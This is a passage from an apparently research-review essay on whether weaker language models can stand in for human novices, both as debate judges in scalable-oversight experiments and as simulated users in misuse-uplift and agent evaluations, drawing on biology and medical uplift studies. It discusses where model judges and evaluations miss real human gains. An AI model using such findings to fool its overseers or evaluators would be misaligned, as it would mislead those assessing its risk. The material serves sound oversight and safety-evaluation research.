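In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave human and model judges the same 47 questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. A debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. The single adviser in consultancy could write 300 words per round, so that judges had the same amount to read. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most convincing one.

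The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their decisions. By the main test, these judges had practised for weeks, so they were no longer beginners at judging arguments, although they knew nothing about the stories.

The table gives the accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for their most persuasive debaters and advisers. The two columns of gains show that accuracy minus the unaided score and do not appear in the paper.

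| Judges | Unaided | With consultancy | With debate | Gain from consultancy | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | +18 points | +28 points |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | +6 points | +28 points |

Models score 12 points below people both without help and with debate, so debate gives both the same uplift. With consultancy, the gap grows to 24 points. Models gain only 6 points from consultancy while people gain 18, so using models as stand-ins underestimates human uplift by two-thirds.

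The unaided scores are the same in both comparisons, so nobody could have used them to predict that the stand-in would be accurate for debate but not for consultancy.

Human and model judges also no longer agree on the uplift from debate if it is measured as a ratio, because debate multiplies people's accuracy by 1.47 and the models' by 1.58. The models rank debate and consultancy correctly, since both kinds of judge do better with debate. But debate's lead over consultancy is 22 points for the models and only 10 for people.

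### How much one experiment can show

The 60% figure for unaided people is less reliable than the others because Khan and colleagues measured it in a separate experiment with 24 different questions. If those questions were easier to guess than the main 47, the true human gains are larger than the table shows, and the exact match on debate is a coincidence.

Whatever the true unaided scores were, the model judges' gain must differ from people's for consultancy, debate or both. If m0 and h0 are the unaided scores of models and people, the stand-in's error is (54 − 78) − (m0 − h0) for consultancy and (76 − 88) − (m0 − h0) for debate. Subtracting one error from the other removes the unaided scores and leaves a difference of 12 points, so the two errors cannot both be zero.

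Sampling error could still account for some of that difference, since 12 points is fewer than six questions out of 47. The researchers repeated the model part of the experiment on 400 questions and again found debate ahead of consultancy, but they did not repeat the human part at that scale.

The models' scores also depended on how the researchers ran them. In further tests, a GPT-4-Turbo judge gained about 4 points of accuracy in debate when it judged each case several times and took the majority answer, and about 6 points when its instructions included examples of past debates. Either change could have pushed model uplift above human uplift, unless it also raised the unaided score. An evaluator therefore has to validate a model in a specific set-up, and repeat the check even if only the instructions change.

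The judges in this experiment also differ from the weak model in the misuse benchmark. Khan and colleagues describe their non-expert models as lacking the story but otherwise as capable as the debaters, while a stand-in like Qwen2.5-7B lacks ability as well as information. When they had Claude 2, a less capable model, judge GPT-4 debaters on question sets including MMLU, debate didn't improve its accuracy. No people took part in that test. Participants in the 2022 experiment gained 18 points on MMLU, but they chatted with an assistant rather than reading a debate, so the results are not directly comparable.

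### What persuades people and what persuades models

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the important evidence from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Only 14% involved a judge who went along with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence. Most of the judges who erred in consultancy had asked questions and got evasive answers.

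The model judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. They preferred longer arguments and tended to be overconfident, whereas people were underconfident in debates. These habits could explain why a single persuasive adviser misled the models more often, though the experiment did not test this directly.

People and models also seem to disagree about which debaters are persuasive. In a further test, the researchers gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, based on how often model judges chose its answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. By the Elo formula, Claude should win about 69% of its debates against GPT-3.5, while GPT-4-Turbo should win only about 59% against Claude. Human judges, however, were almost equally accurate whether both debaters were copies of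 Claude or copies of GPT-3.5, and clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo.

The comparison is rough because the questions differed between these experiments. If it holds, it weakens the case for using a stand-in even to rank helpers, because results with a model judge would show a large difference between Claude and GPT-3.5 that human judges barely notice.

Later studies don't show a consistent direction of error either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims, and also tested models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time and people 70.1%. The models were about 8 points more accurate than people here, whereas model judges were 12 points less accurate in the experiment with science fiction stories.

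The most recent comparison again had the opposite result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and weaker models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. As the title indicates, the weaker models did not improve in the same way, so an evaluator who relied on them would have missed the human gain of about 16 percentage points.

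### A 2026 debate experiment without people

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate with newer models and used only language models as judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, and the proposer defended its own solution rather than one the researchers had assigned.

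They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

The study's purpose is to label answers as right or wrong for developers to use in training. Developers already use models for this labeling, so the result is useful even if the judges don't behave like people. Applying it to human supervision requires the further assumption that people respond to a critic as these weak models do, which the study does not test. Treating the misuse benchmark as evidence about novices requires the same kind of assumption.

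Weak models with similar unaided ability can differ in how much a critic helps them. Working alone, Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and gpt-oss-20B solved 59%, so an evaluator choosing between them by unaided ability would have had little reason to prefer one. With a critic from its own model family, the Qwen judge gained 14 points over consultancy, while gpt-oss-20B gained 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

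Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The second condition failed for gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of a sample of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because it tended to summarise the criticism instead. Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

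Novices may also differ in whether they check advice or accept it, and a single model's tendency to check may change with its instructions. With simpler instructions, the Qwen judge's gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.3, mainly because it did better in consultancy.

### Where misuse differs from oversight

Scalable oversight and misuse evaluation have a similar problem. Oversight researchers want to know how people will supervise systems more capable than today's, and misuse evaluators want to know what attackers could do with a new model. Neither group can safely observe the real situation in advance, so both study a weak agent that gets help from a strong one and use current weak models to represent people.

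Oversight researchers, however, usually need less from the substitute than misuse evaluators do. Kenton and colleagues chose judges that were weaker than the debaters or equal to them, and did not try to match any group of people. They wanted to know which methods work across a gap in ability, so it was useful to test gaps of several sizes. A misuse evaluator may have to decide whether a model significantly helps a specific population, which requires estimating how much those people gain. The experiments with both human and model judges show that the size of the gain is much less reliable than the ranking of methods.

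#### A misleading adviser and a cooperative one

An overseer has to notice when an adviser is misleading them. In the consultancy experiments with assigned answers, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. An attacker's tool normally gives the most helpful answer it can, if it answers at all. Attackers still need some scepticism because, as Brown and colleagues point out, answers obtained through jailbreaks are often vague or wrong. But they don't usually face an opponent arguing as convincingly as possible for a false answer.

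In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it considers correct, which is closer to the attacker's situation. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions in the tasks with a private article, 84% in the text tasks without one and 71% in the task with images. Judges usually chose the same answer as the adviser, whether or not it was correct.

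This creates a problem for measuring uplift with a stand-in. A judge that always followed the adviser would get the same score as the adviser, so its result with help would measure only the strong model and provide almost no evidence about how a weak agent uses advice.

There is also little human evidence on this cooperative arrangement. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported that there was no known public test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Earlier human experiments found an advantage for debate over consultancy, but in settings where the adviser was often assigned the wrong side.

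#### Choosing an answer and finishing a task

Debate relies on the idea that it is easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one, and the judge only has to recognise the better of two answers. An attacker has to carry out a procedure, and someone who can pick the right instruction from a list may still be unable to follow it.

A perfect match on single questions can also become a large error on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each as difficult as one of the questions about science fiction stories, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. With help, people who get each step right 88% of the time would finish about 28% of attempts (0.88^10), while models that get each step right 76% of the time would finish about 6%. Without help, both would finish fewer than 1%.

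Human uplift on the whole task would be about 27 points and model uplift about 6, even though debate gave both 28 points on each step. The calculation is hypothetical, and real attackers can sometimes correct a mistake and try again. But it shows why an evaluator can't validate a stand-in on short questions and assume it works for a complete attack.

#### Answers that someone can check

Sandwiching depends on someone knowing the right answer at the end. This was easy for the story questions, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and judged unambiguous. They could then give the same harmless questions to people and models and score both against the same answer key.

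Misuse evaluators rarely have such a key, because nobody can carry out an attack plan to see whether the experts graded it correctly. Two experts may also disagree about whether a missing detail would stop an attacker or only delay them. Even if stand-ins and people agree on safer proxy tasks, they may not agree on the dangerous ones. Oversight researchers face a similar problem when they extend results from current models to superhuman systems, but they can at least directly observe how people judge today's models.

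#### The cost of being wrong

In oversight research, a stand-in that gains less than people do makes a method look less useful than it is. Researchers may waste time looking for an alternative, but they won't trust supervision that doesn't work. In misuse evaluation, the same error makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, and a developer may release it without adequate safeguards.

If the stand-in gains more than people do, the error is instead more serious for oversight research. An oversight researcher may rely on human judges who can't detect false answers, while a misuse evaluator only raises a false alarm.

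Weak judges are therefore often a cautious choice for oversight research, as long as they use help no better than people would. A cautious misuse evaluation, however, needs a stand-in that uses help at least as well as novices do. The model judges with a single adviser gained only a third as much as people did, so a misuse evaluation with the same error would have underestimated the risk.

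## Simulated users compared with real people

In most of the debate experiments, the model judges gave their own answers. Companies that build chatbots more often have a language model play the user in test conversations, because hiring people for thousands of them is expensive. Researchers have now had real people hold some of the same conversations, and found that people and models ask for help differently.

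### Imitating a novice and attempting the novice's task

An evaluator without novices could use imitation, which means telling a capable model to behave like a novice and serve as a simulated user. The evaluator could also use substitution, which means giving the task to a model that is very bad at it. Brown and colleagues used substitution when they had Qwen2.5-7B answer biology questions as well as it could.

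A model can imitate a less knowledgeable person only if it can answer without using knowledge that person lacks. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils got about 69% right, and the models got 96% to 99%. Random guessing scored 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. More capable models imitated the pupils less well.

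With a simulated novice like this, an evaluator would find almost no uplift. A simulated pupil who starts at 97% can gain three points at most, while the real pupils could gain 31. Substitution avoids this problem because it uses a model that is actually weak. Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by restricting the model to answering from a small number of statements it had picked from the text.

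Findings about how simulated users write to a helper are more relevant to using a model in place of a novice attacker. Developers train most chat models to be helpful assistants, and that training probably affects the messages a model writes both when it plays a beginner and when it works on its own task. This is an inference, because researchers comparing simulated users with people have observed only models that were imitating someone.

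### Customers played by people and by models

The largest of these comparisons uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. The agent, a model that can look up and change records, has to help the customer within the company's policies. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

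In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success rate come from the customers.

People wrote much less than simulated users. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, which was to return an air purifier, the person typed a name and a postcode when asked and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, restated the order number and the refund method, and finished in three turns. On a subset of 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. The simulator UserLM-8B included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order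 numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, and often did so when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B hedged in only 3% of its messages and used phrases such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people did. On the 50-task subset, people asked the agent to explain itself in 0.8% of messages, and GPT-5-mini never did.

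People were also more likely to complain when something went wrong, while the simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%. These rates come from matching words across all messages, so they don't show how often each behaviour followed a mistake. In an airline task where the agent had opened the wrong booking, the person repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

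Zhou and colleagues describe the result as an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. A customer can't change the company's records without the agent, so unaided success (m0 for models and h0 for people in the misuse benchmark's notation) is zero for both. The simulator with the highest success rate therefore overestimates uplift by 14 points. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the simulators' habits one at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from volunteering information and how much from patience or politeness.

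The program's definition of success also differed from the customers'. Customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program scored as successes. The 14 points therefore measure how often the agent reached the expected database state, not how often it satisfied customers.

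When GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire as the human customers, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. The generous ratings would matter if a stand-in had to decide when a helper's advice was good enough to act on, but they matter little if someone else scores the stand-in's answers.

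More capable models don't always imitate people better. Zhou and colleagues combine their measures into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the 69.5 of Qwen2.5-7B, which Brown and colleagues used as a stand-in. Qwen2.5-7B got that score for playing a customer, so it doesn't show that the model asks for help with biology as a beginner would.

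Telling the model to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, such as to reveal information gradually and to show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave less information at the start, both of which brought it closer to people. But it also hedged about twice as often as people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

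#### Where the simulator makes the agent look worse

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers made some tasks easier for the agent and others harder. They sorted 18 τ-bench shop tasks by how often the agent succeeded when GPT-4o played the customer. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five attempts with GPT-4o, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts with GPT-4o, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

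Chance probably explains some of this. Five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 31% will all fail about 16% of the time, and the researchers would then have put the task in the hardest group. The same problem affects any benchmark that selects questions based on a model's failures, as Brown and colleagues did.

Most of the disagreement between the simulator and real people disappears when success rates are averaged across tasks. Seshadri and colleagues took equal numbers of tasks from six difficulty levels, so the average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design. With people it was 45.2%. The averages differ by about five points, but the gap was 21 points or more at two of the levels.

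The choice of simulator also affects the result. On the full set of shop tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Among real people, the agent's success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated user could match both groups. The simulator was less accurate for the second group.

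Simulated customers also don't give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench customer ends the conversation only once its goal is met, so its persistence is fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues' stand-in is similarly persistent.

### Members of the public with a medical assistant

A medical trial in Britain has a useful control group, which the customer-service experiments lack because nobody can complete their tasks alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults written descriptions of everyday medical problems. The participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant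 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, as a control group, to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who had a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. Human uplift was therefore about zero for choosing an action and negative for naming conditions, although the models alone did better than the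 people at both.

Part of the gap between the models alone and people using them may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, which favored longer lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because people using a model also chose the right action less often than the models did alone, and that question allowed only one answer. The difference in choosing the right action was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3.

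#### Two places where information was lost

Bean and colleagues checked whether a relevant condition came up in each conversation. The table compares how often this happened with how often each model named one when given the whole scenario directly.

| Model | Alone | Mentioned in conversation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32 points |
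| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 18 points |

The first loss occurred because people told the models too little or the models misunderstood them. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Participants had the full description in front of them, so they left things out because they didn't know what mattered. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as a real illness would, to make it harder to tell.

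Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models made errors too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was at least as large. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations but appeared in at most about a third of final answers, a further drop of at least 31 percentage points for each model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were right, so people picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance.

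#### What simulated patients predicted

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult the same three models. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points more often than real participants did. The 60.7% was still well below the 94.9% that the models scored alone, so the simulation reproduced some of the difficulty of asking for help, but at most slightly more than half of the drop seen with real participants.

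The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When the task was choosing an action, a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only two or three points among people. When the task was naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

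The gap between simulated patients and people changed from one scenario to the next, so an evaluator can't correct the simulation by subtracting a constant, such as 26 points, from every simulated score.

The experiment also can't show what uplift a simulation would have found, because the researchers didn't simulate patients without an assistant. GPT-4o has extensive medical knowledge, which a simulated control group might have used despite its instructions, as the simulated fifth-graders did. The control group's baseline would then have been too high as well, which might have cancelled some of the error in the estimated uplift.

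Bean and colleagues collected their human data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now old. A newer assistant might ask better questions and recover some of the information people leave out, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the models and the people using them. Zhang found a similar problem in biology, where assisted novices often did worse than the models alone. However, Bean and colleagues' scenarios described common conditions whose symptoms people may recognise, and they caution that results might differ for rare ones.

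### Simulators trained on human conversations

Most of these simulators are assistants told to play a person, but researchers can instead train a model on messages that real people wrote. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants performed much worse with simulators trained this way, exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden.

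An agent's lower success rate doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. Zhou and colleagues included four models trained for user simulation or humanlike behaviour, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. None of the four resembled people more closely overall than the best general-purpose models did.

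*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for human data. The researchers trained a simulator on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. They then trained copies of a small assistant, each with a different simulator, and rewarded them for conversations that other models rated highly.

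To test the results, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. People preferred the assistant trained with the human-data simulator to the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons. They preferred the one trained with a role-playing model to the original in only 50.6%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

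Larger simulators helped only if they were trained on human data. On a separate benchmark of real user requests, the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator of this kind beat the original assistant 75.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a 7-billion-parameter version. Making the role-playing simulator larger did not help significantly. This suggests the role-playing models did poorly because of what they had learned to do, rather than a lack of ability.

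The study with people measured which assistant they preferred. It did not test whether the simulator could predict how often they would succeed, so a simulator that is useful for training an assistant may still give a wrong estimate of uplift. On the benchmark, training with the human-data simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on such tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. Most misuse tasks also have right and wrong answers, so the human-data simulator might have little advantage there.

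A developer who wanted to use this method in misuse evaluations would need conversations with beginners attempting technical procedures they had never learned. *OdysSim* (2026) warns that simulating average behaviour better does not mean simulating a specific population better, and most WildChat users were not attempting such procedures. Records from uplift trials would be a closer match, but the largest trials have at most a few hundred participants, and the developer would have to set aside some of their records to test the simulator.

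#### Comparisons that a simulator can still support

Researchers can give every new model the same simulated user, repeat the conversation many times and change one thing at a time. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. This approach would suit misuse evaluators, who often need to know whether a new model helps more than the last one.

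Rankings of systems based on simulated users need to be checked against real people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared three systems for summarising articles, two of which learned from a user's edits. When GPT-4o played the user, both learning systems quickly did better than the one that didn't learn. With 30 people, only one of the learning systems improved over the session. Even that result is doubtful, because the eight people who used that system seem mostly to have deleted sentences instead of rewriting them. The study is small, but a simulated user would be unlikely to take that shortcut.

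Running several simulators does not replace comparing them with real people. *Wrong Together* (2026) explains that models may agree because they share an error. If every simulator writes clearer requests than a beginner would, five of them could produce similar estimates of uplift that are all too high.

### How the stand-in's requests affect a misuse estimate

None of these studies tested misuse, but they suggest that a fluent, cooperative stand-in may get more help from a strong model than a novice would. The medical participants started with a complete description, as the weak model did in Brown and colleagues' benchmark, but they lost information both when they asked for help and when they used the answer. If novices do the same with a biology problem, m1 will be higher than h1, and the estimate of human uplift will be too high unless the stand-in's baseline is too high by as much.

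A very weak stand-in could make the estimate too low. The agent did worse with the specialised simulators than with people, and Qwen2.5-7B made poorer use of GPT-5's help than larger models did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the estimate is too high just because the stand-in is polite and thorough.

Safeguards make it harder to predict whether a simulated attacker would get more or less help than a real beginner. A clear and complete request for a dangerous step is easier for a helper to answer, but probably also easier for it to recognise and refuse. A beginner who asks vague questions in small pieces might get less useful answers but fewer refusals. The customer-service and medical studies can't settle this because their users had no harmful purpose.

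Real attackers would also be more motivated than people paid £2.25 to respond to two imaginary illnesses. They could rephrase a question, return the next day or learn to use the model better. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied adults solving board-game puzzles with an assistant that knew the best move. Those who explained their own thinking tended to do better on later puzzles without help, and those who just asked for the move tended to do worse. The study shows only a correlation, but it suggests that the same assistant would leave some novices much more capable than others. An attacker who has to work at a lab bench without a chatbot would have to rely on what they had learned.

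*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, advises against relying on simulated people where mistakes could cause harm. Misuse evaluators could make a stand-in less fluent, for instance by withholding part of the task description until the helper asks for more, or by letting it give up. But when Zhou and colleagues used instructions to correct GPT-5-mini's habits, it imitated customers less well overall, so evaluators would have to test each change against conversations with real novices.

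## Novices and models on the same computer-based biology tasks

The British medical trial compared people using a model with the model alone, but only on everyday illnesses. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison on biology tasks relevant to misuse. Scale Labs ran this second study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Participants worked on computers and handled no biological materials.

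### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

Ten of the novices answered six sets of exam-style questions. Most had degrees in humanities or social sciences, such as English, film and psychology. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, could program in Python, and worked on the two sets that involved coding.

The study did not perfectly separate novices from non-novices. One person in the control group wrote about drawing on past laboratory work to answer a question. According to Scale Labs, some participants in both groups also had experience evaluating or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

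| Task set | Type of task | Tasks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting questions | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical laboratory questions | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Questions on common techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Questions on literature, figures and data | 28 | 1.5 hours |
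| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard short-answer questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design task in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants in the control condition could use only the internet. Those in the other condition could also use several 2025 frontier models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every 30 minutes, participants in both conditions wrote down their best answer and how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they decided they had made no progress since the last check.

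Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' honesty to keep models out of the control condition. They also used a language model to sort participants' written comments into categories, and it recorded a refusal by a language model for 22.1% of control participants, compared with 24.7% of participants with models. The sorting may be unreliable, or some control participants may have used a model during the study or been writing about one they had used elsewhere. If some did use one during the study, the baseline is too high and the true uplift is larger than the study found.

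The models had their usual safeguards, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from the same sorting of comments, and the questions suggested to prompt those comments did not mention refusals. The percentages for this condition all fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part in the study, so the total probably counts some people more than once.

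### What the fourfold gain means

In the main result, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a success rate of about 18%.

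That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' adjusted success rates of approximately 5% without models and over 17% with them. The ratio of these rates, the measure Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, is about 3.5. The difference is 12 or 13 percentage points.

Odds ratios like this one usually come from a logistic model, such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = c + b·x + u + v

where p is the chance that a particular person gets a particular question right. The variable x is 1 if the person has a model and 0 otherwise, u is that person's general ability, and v is how easy the question is. The odds ratio is e^b. Zhang and colleagues describe models of this form for the yes-or-no measures in their analysis of participants' comments.

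Separate terms for people and questions matter in a study where ten people answered six of the eight task sets. Without them, an unusually able participant's high scores could be mistaken for an effect of the model. Treating every answer as independent would also make the confidence interval too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

The gain that an odds ratio represents depends on a group's starting success rate. With a ratio of 4.16, people who start at 1% reach only 4%, a gain of three points, while people who start at 50% reach 81%, a gain of 31 points. At the study's baseline of about 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to success rates of 12% to 27% with help. A novice with models therefore still fails most of the time, which is easy to miss in the phrase "4.16 times more accurate".

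The results for individual task sets show that the ranking can depend on the measure used. The differences and ratios below are calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
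| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

VCT has the largest ratio in the table but the smallest positive difference. Its ratio is also sensitive to a few answers. If two people in each condition answered each of the 60 questions, the control condition produced about six correct answers out of 120. Three more correct guesses there would have lowered the ratio from 5.4 to about 3.7, but the difference by only 2.5 points.

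The coding result may be based on very few people. Fifteen participants attempted each ABC-Bench task, and the scores are consistent with seven of the nine people with models succeeding and one of the six without. On another task in the same set, everyone in both conditions scored zero.

#### The long task where models did not help

Participants with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, Long-Form Virology, the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for this task and up to two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues think the models helped less because participants had to read the paper but not search for it. One control participant similarly commented that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required finding information.

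This explanation is plausible, though the study did not test it by withholding the paper from some participants. If it is right, the same model could give a large or negligible uplift depending on what the control group already has. Scale Labs reports that the largest gaps between conditions appeared on longer and more complex tasks, but the longest task showed no gap in the models' favour.

#### Novices with models and experts without them

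Zhang and colleagues had scores on four task sets from experts who could use only the internet. Novices with models did better than the experts on three of them, including VCT (27.7% against 22.2%) and HPCT (41.3% against 31.0%). Experts did better on MBCT (32.5% against 25.3%). The VCT comparison is demanding because, as Anthropic points out, the scientists who set that baseline answered questions within their own speciality.

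The novices answered more exam questions correctly than experts who had no model, but they did not become experts themselves. An expert with a model might have outscored both groups. The experts' scores are useful mainly as a measure of how hard the questions were.

### Models alone and the novices who used them

On most task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model alone scored higher than everyone else, including the novices who could consult it. The gap varied greatly.

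| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 25.3% | 49.2% | 24 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18 points |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 0 points |
| HLE | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −7 points |

The MBCT and LAB-Bench figures appear to be for the best model, whereas the HPCT figure is an average, so the last column mixes two comparisons. On MBCT, novices using models got about half as many questions right as the model did alone.

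On HLE, the novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an extended exchange between a person and a model is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 18 questions with one participant each. The novices answered five correctly, and the best model's score is equivalent to just under four, so the novices led by about one question.

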